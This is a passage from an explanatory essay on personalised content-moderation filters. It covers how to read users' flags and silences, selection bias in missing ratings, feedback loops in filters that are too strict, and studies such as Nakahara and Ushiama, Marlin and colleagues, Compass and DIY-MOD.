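Most posts get no response. The user may not have seen the post, may have read it without minding, or may have minded but moved on. The Lisbon Council's *Children Aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*, which charts survey data from the UK regulator Ofcom, shows that 47% of children who came across harmful content ignored it or scrolled past.

Twenty of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, expecting the platform to register their dislike. One preferred this to pressing "not interested", which she thought might keep the post from people who needed it.

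A user's silence about a post is weak evidence that it didn't offend her. Suppose she objects to half of all contested posts and flags one in five of those she objects to. Out of every 100 contested posts, she flags 10 and leaves 90 unflagged, but 40 of those 90 offended her. The absence of a flag therefore lowers the chance that a contested post offended her only from 50% to 44%, and by even less if she may not have seen the post.

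A system that counted every unflagged post as acceptable would conclude that she objects to only 10% of contested posts. The simple model would then put her strictness at −2.2, lower than that of about 99% of users, when it is really 0. More data would only make the system more confident in the wrong number. PRISM, the filter built by Gajewska and colleagues, has the same problem because its rules let an unflagged post raise a threshold.

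### Learning from flags alone

Because silence is so hard to interpret, a system could ignore it and learn only from what people flag. Nakahara and Ushiama (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Offensive News Comments by Considering the Characteristics of Commenters*, tried this with five "offensive" marks per person, taken from a survey rather than from live flags. They had 250 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site each judge 400 replies to news tweets, and counted a reply as offensive to a reader if she agreed or strongly agreed that it was.

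The method had three steps:

1. Take five comments that the reader marked offensive, all posted in the first two weeks of April 2022.
2. Use the language model BERT to turn each comment and its news story into a list of numbers, and average the five lists to make the reader's profile.
3. Combine the profile with the numbers for a new comment, and have a trained network estimate the chance that the comment will offend her.

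In a second version, the researchers added information about each commenter, derived from that person's other posts. This could help when a reader's five marks cover only one or two news stories, because the reader might dislike a certain kind of commenter whatever the topic.

Nakahara and Ushiama scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a filter goes from hiding only the comments it rates most likely to be offensive to hiding everything. The model with no profile scored 0.223, the simple profile 0.334 and the profile with commenter information 0.339. The published figures imply that readers found about 16% of the test comments offensive, so a random ranking would score about 0.16.

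The profiles helped, but not enough to make a good filter. With a cut-off of 50%, the version with commenter information caught 33% of the comments that offended the reader, and only 38% of the comments it hid offended her. It classified 80.4% of comments correctly, while a filter that hid nothing would have classified about 84% correctly. Nakahara and Ushiama call the performance insufficient for practical use.

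A new user would probably get even worse predictions. The profiles contained only comments that readers had marked offensive, but the network had trained on both offensive and inoffensive ratings from the same 192 readers. It could have learned to identify a reader from the five comments in her profile and use how often she had objected in the training data. The researchers also had to leave out the 58 people who had marked fewer than five comments offensive in those two weeks, and who were presumably more lenient on average.

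The test comments were newer than the ones in the profiles, which is a strength because a profile has to work on comments about future news. But readers apparently judged the old and new comments in the same survey, so the test did not measure whether their opinions change over time.

A profile made only of flags doesn't show how many posts the user read without flagging. Suppose two users have each flagged five contested posts, but one has read five such posts and the other has read 50. With the same prior as before, the simple model gives the first user a 76% chance of flagging the next contested post and the second user a 14% chance. Counting flags can't distinguish these users, but the flagged posts themselves give a rough idea of how strict each user is, because lenient people rarely flag mild posts.

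Negative examples also help to explain the flags. The user who objected to the church joke and the sexual remark had accepted a string of swearing and a sneer at a politician. Those two accepted posts are the only evidence that she isn't strict about everything, and a system that kept only her flags would have discarded that evidence.

### Why missing ratings are not a random sample

Statisticians call ratings "missing at random" if, given the ratings a system has, the chance that another is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Many recommendation methods rely on this assumption. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) is the classic demonstration that it fails for music ratings.

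Marlin and colleagues asked listeners to LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service that let people rate songs as they played, to each rate ten random songs from a set of 1,000. They then compared these ratings with ones the same people had chosen to give during normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well, so the difference came mainly from which songs people chose to rate.

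About 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. While 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, only 37% said so for songs they felt neutral about.

Although 78% also said they very often rated songs they *hated*, Marlin and colleagues estimated that the database held a rating for only 1.4% of the songs a listener would give one star, compared with 22.5% of those she would give five. This is probably because LaunchCast used people's ratings to choose what to play, so they seldom heard songs they hated. Some ratings were missing because the listener chose not to rate a song, and others because the system chose not to play it. A content filter creates the second kind of gap every time it hides a post.

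Ignoring this selection made predictions much worse. A model that treated missing ratings as random was off by an average of 1.21 points on the five-point scale when it predicted ratings for the random songs. A model that allowed the chance of rating a song to depend on whether the person liked it was off by 0.71. An ordinary test on held-out ratings from the database would have hidden the problem, because those ratings came from the same biased selection.

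The improvement depended on having some random ratings. Marlin and colleagues estimated the chances from 400 other listeners who had each rated ten random songs. When the model learned the chances during training instead, it was far less accurate, even when it started from these estimates. A moderation filter could do the equivalent by asking a few hundred users about randomly chosen posts and using their answers to interpret everyone else's flags and silences.

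### The filtering loop

A filter that is too strict can hide the posts that would reveal its mistake. Suppose a user objects to posts above 0.7 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. If the filter sets her limit at 0.9, she will see posts between 0.7 and 0.9 and flag some of them, which will bring the estimate down. If the filter sets her limit at 0.4, it will hide posts between 0.4 and 0.7 that she would have accepted, and she can't correct it because she never sees them. She will flag nothing, just as she would if the limit were right.

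A filter that is too lenient therefore tends to get corrected after the user sees some unpleasant posts, while one that is too strict stays that way. This makes a string of early flags risky. A new user in a bad mood who flags three of the first four posts she sees may get a filter so strict that she can't show how tolerant she usually is.

The loop is not completely closed if people's answers involve some chance, as they do in the simple model. A strict user would occasionally flag even a mild post, so a long run of mild posts without a flag is weak evidence of leniency. But mild posts provide far less evidence than contested ones, and even less if the user flags only a fifth of what offends her.

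### Test items and review lists

The direct way to break the loop is to occasionally show the user a post that the filter would normally hide and ask whether she minds it. Suppose a fairly lenient user, with a strictness of −1, objects to 27% of contested posts but happened to flag three of the first four. The simple model estimates her strictness at 0.5, so the filter hides contested posts. If it shows her some anyway, it takes about five answers on average to bring the estimate below 0, and contested posts then return to her feed. She will have objected to one or two of the five.

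The same test exposes a strict user to more posts that offend her. With a strictness of 1, she objects to 73% of contested posts, so five test items will include three or four that offend her, and from those she learns only that the filter was right.

People also ignore questions. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested brief questions inside the YouTube Shorts feed for ten days. Participants had said which kinds of video they wanted to see more of or avoid, and the system asked about videos when it was unsure whether they matched those preferences. Of these prompts, 33.7% produced usable feedback. At that rate, getting five answers would take about 15 test items, and the strict user would object to 11 of them.

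A filter can reduce this problem by testing with posts just above a user's estimated limit, and never with threats or other content that nearly everyone finds offensive. It could also let users switch the tests off. The filter might then stay too strict, but for some people that risk is clearly preferable to seeing the test posts.

A review list is gentler. The filter keeps hidden posts in a separate place, each with a short description, and the user restores any she wouldn't have minded. She decides when to look, so nothing unpleasant turns up while she is relaxing. But reviewing the list takes time, and reading about things she wanted to avoid may itself be upsetting.

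She also has to remember that the list exists. In the Compass study, the seven people whose version had no in-feed questions made only one refinement to their preferences between them in ten days, and one forgot about the system. The eight who received questions made an average of 11.5 refinements each, mostly without leaving the feed, and rated the system just as easy to use.

Even so, the questions had no clear effect on unwanted content. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

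Review lists also have a selection problem, because people will open the posts that look harmless or intriguing. Opening a post does not mean approving of it, so the system should ask the user afterwards whether she would have minded seeing it in her feed. It should also put a few randomly chosen posts at the top, for the same reason that Marlin and colleagues needed random songs.

### Stating sensitivities in words

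A user can prevent much of this guesswork by saying what she wants to avoid. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes DIY-MOD, a browser extension for Reddit that works this way. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had found ordinary posts distressing because of phobias, trauma or events in their lives.

Many of the things these people dreaded would score close to zero on any common severity scale. One had a phobia of jewellery, and found piercings the worst. Another found friends' pregnancy announcements painful after a miscarriage. A strictness number would be useless to either of them, and few sets of four test posts would include a photograph of earrings. They also had little faith in teaching a platform by example. The woman with the jewellery phobia said TikTok's option to see less of something tended to bring her more of it.

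In DIY-MOD, a user describes her sensitivity in her own words, and a language model asks follow-up questions, such as whether she minds all jewellery or only certain kinds. She chooses how strongly the filter should react, whether it applies to text or images, and, since moods change, whether it lasts a day, a week or indefinitely. When a post matches, the system usually alters it instead of removing it, for example by blurring part of a picture, painting over an object or rewriting a sentence. A label marks the change, and the user can click to see the original, so she can review what was filtered without leaving the feed.

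Rashed and Jahanbakhsh ran two user studies. In the first, 15 people created filters and browsed their own Reddit feeds for about an hour while describing their reactions. They reported feeling more in control, but several worried about ending up in a bubble. Some were glad that the filter occasionally failed, because they didn't think complete control was healthy. These failures happened to test the filters, but some participants saw no matching posts during the hour, so the session could not show how well their filters worked.

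In the second study, 12 of the 15 participants returned and compared pairs of altered versions of the same posts, with the system's first choice set against one of its next four. They preferred the first choice 63% of the time for images and 79% for text, where 50% would mean the ranking didn't help. Blurring sometimes backfired by making people curious about what was underneath, which is another reason not to treat a click on a hidden post as tolerance.

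These percentages measure whether the system chose a good disguise, not whether it chose the right posts. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh checked a sample of its edits themselves and found that about 7% of the altered images had something obscured that didn't match the user's filter. Neither study measured how many distressing posts the system missed, or compared a written description with a profile built from the same person's ratings. Most of the people in the first interviews also had sensitivities they could name. "No spiders" is easy to write down, but it is much harder to describe when a joke about a politician becomes too rude.

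Some evidence from ordinary feeds suggests that asking people what they want works. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants 48% of the time preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and 29% of the time preferred a baseline feed. People who instead described what they wanted in a structured manual task showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed, so an interview's follow-up questions may matter. But the study measured which feed people liked, not which posts offended them.

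Descriptions also miss things that people don't know about themselves. One of the 12 people in the first DIY-MOD interviews had such a severe phobia of centipedes that she once threw and broke her phone when she saw a picture of one. She had the same reaction to a brain coral in her son's book about the ocean, because its pattern looked like centipedes. She could have flagged a picture of the coral on seeing it, but she probably wouldn't have thought to add it to a filter beforehand.
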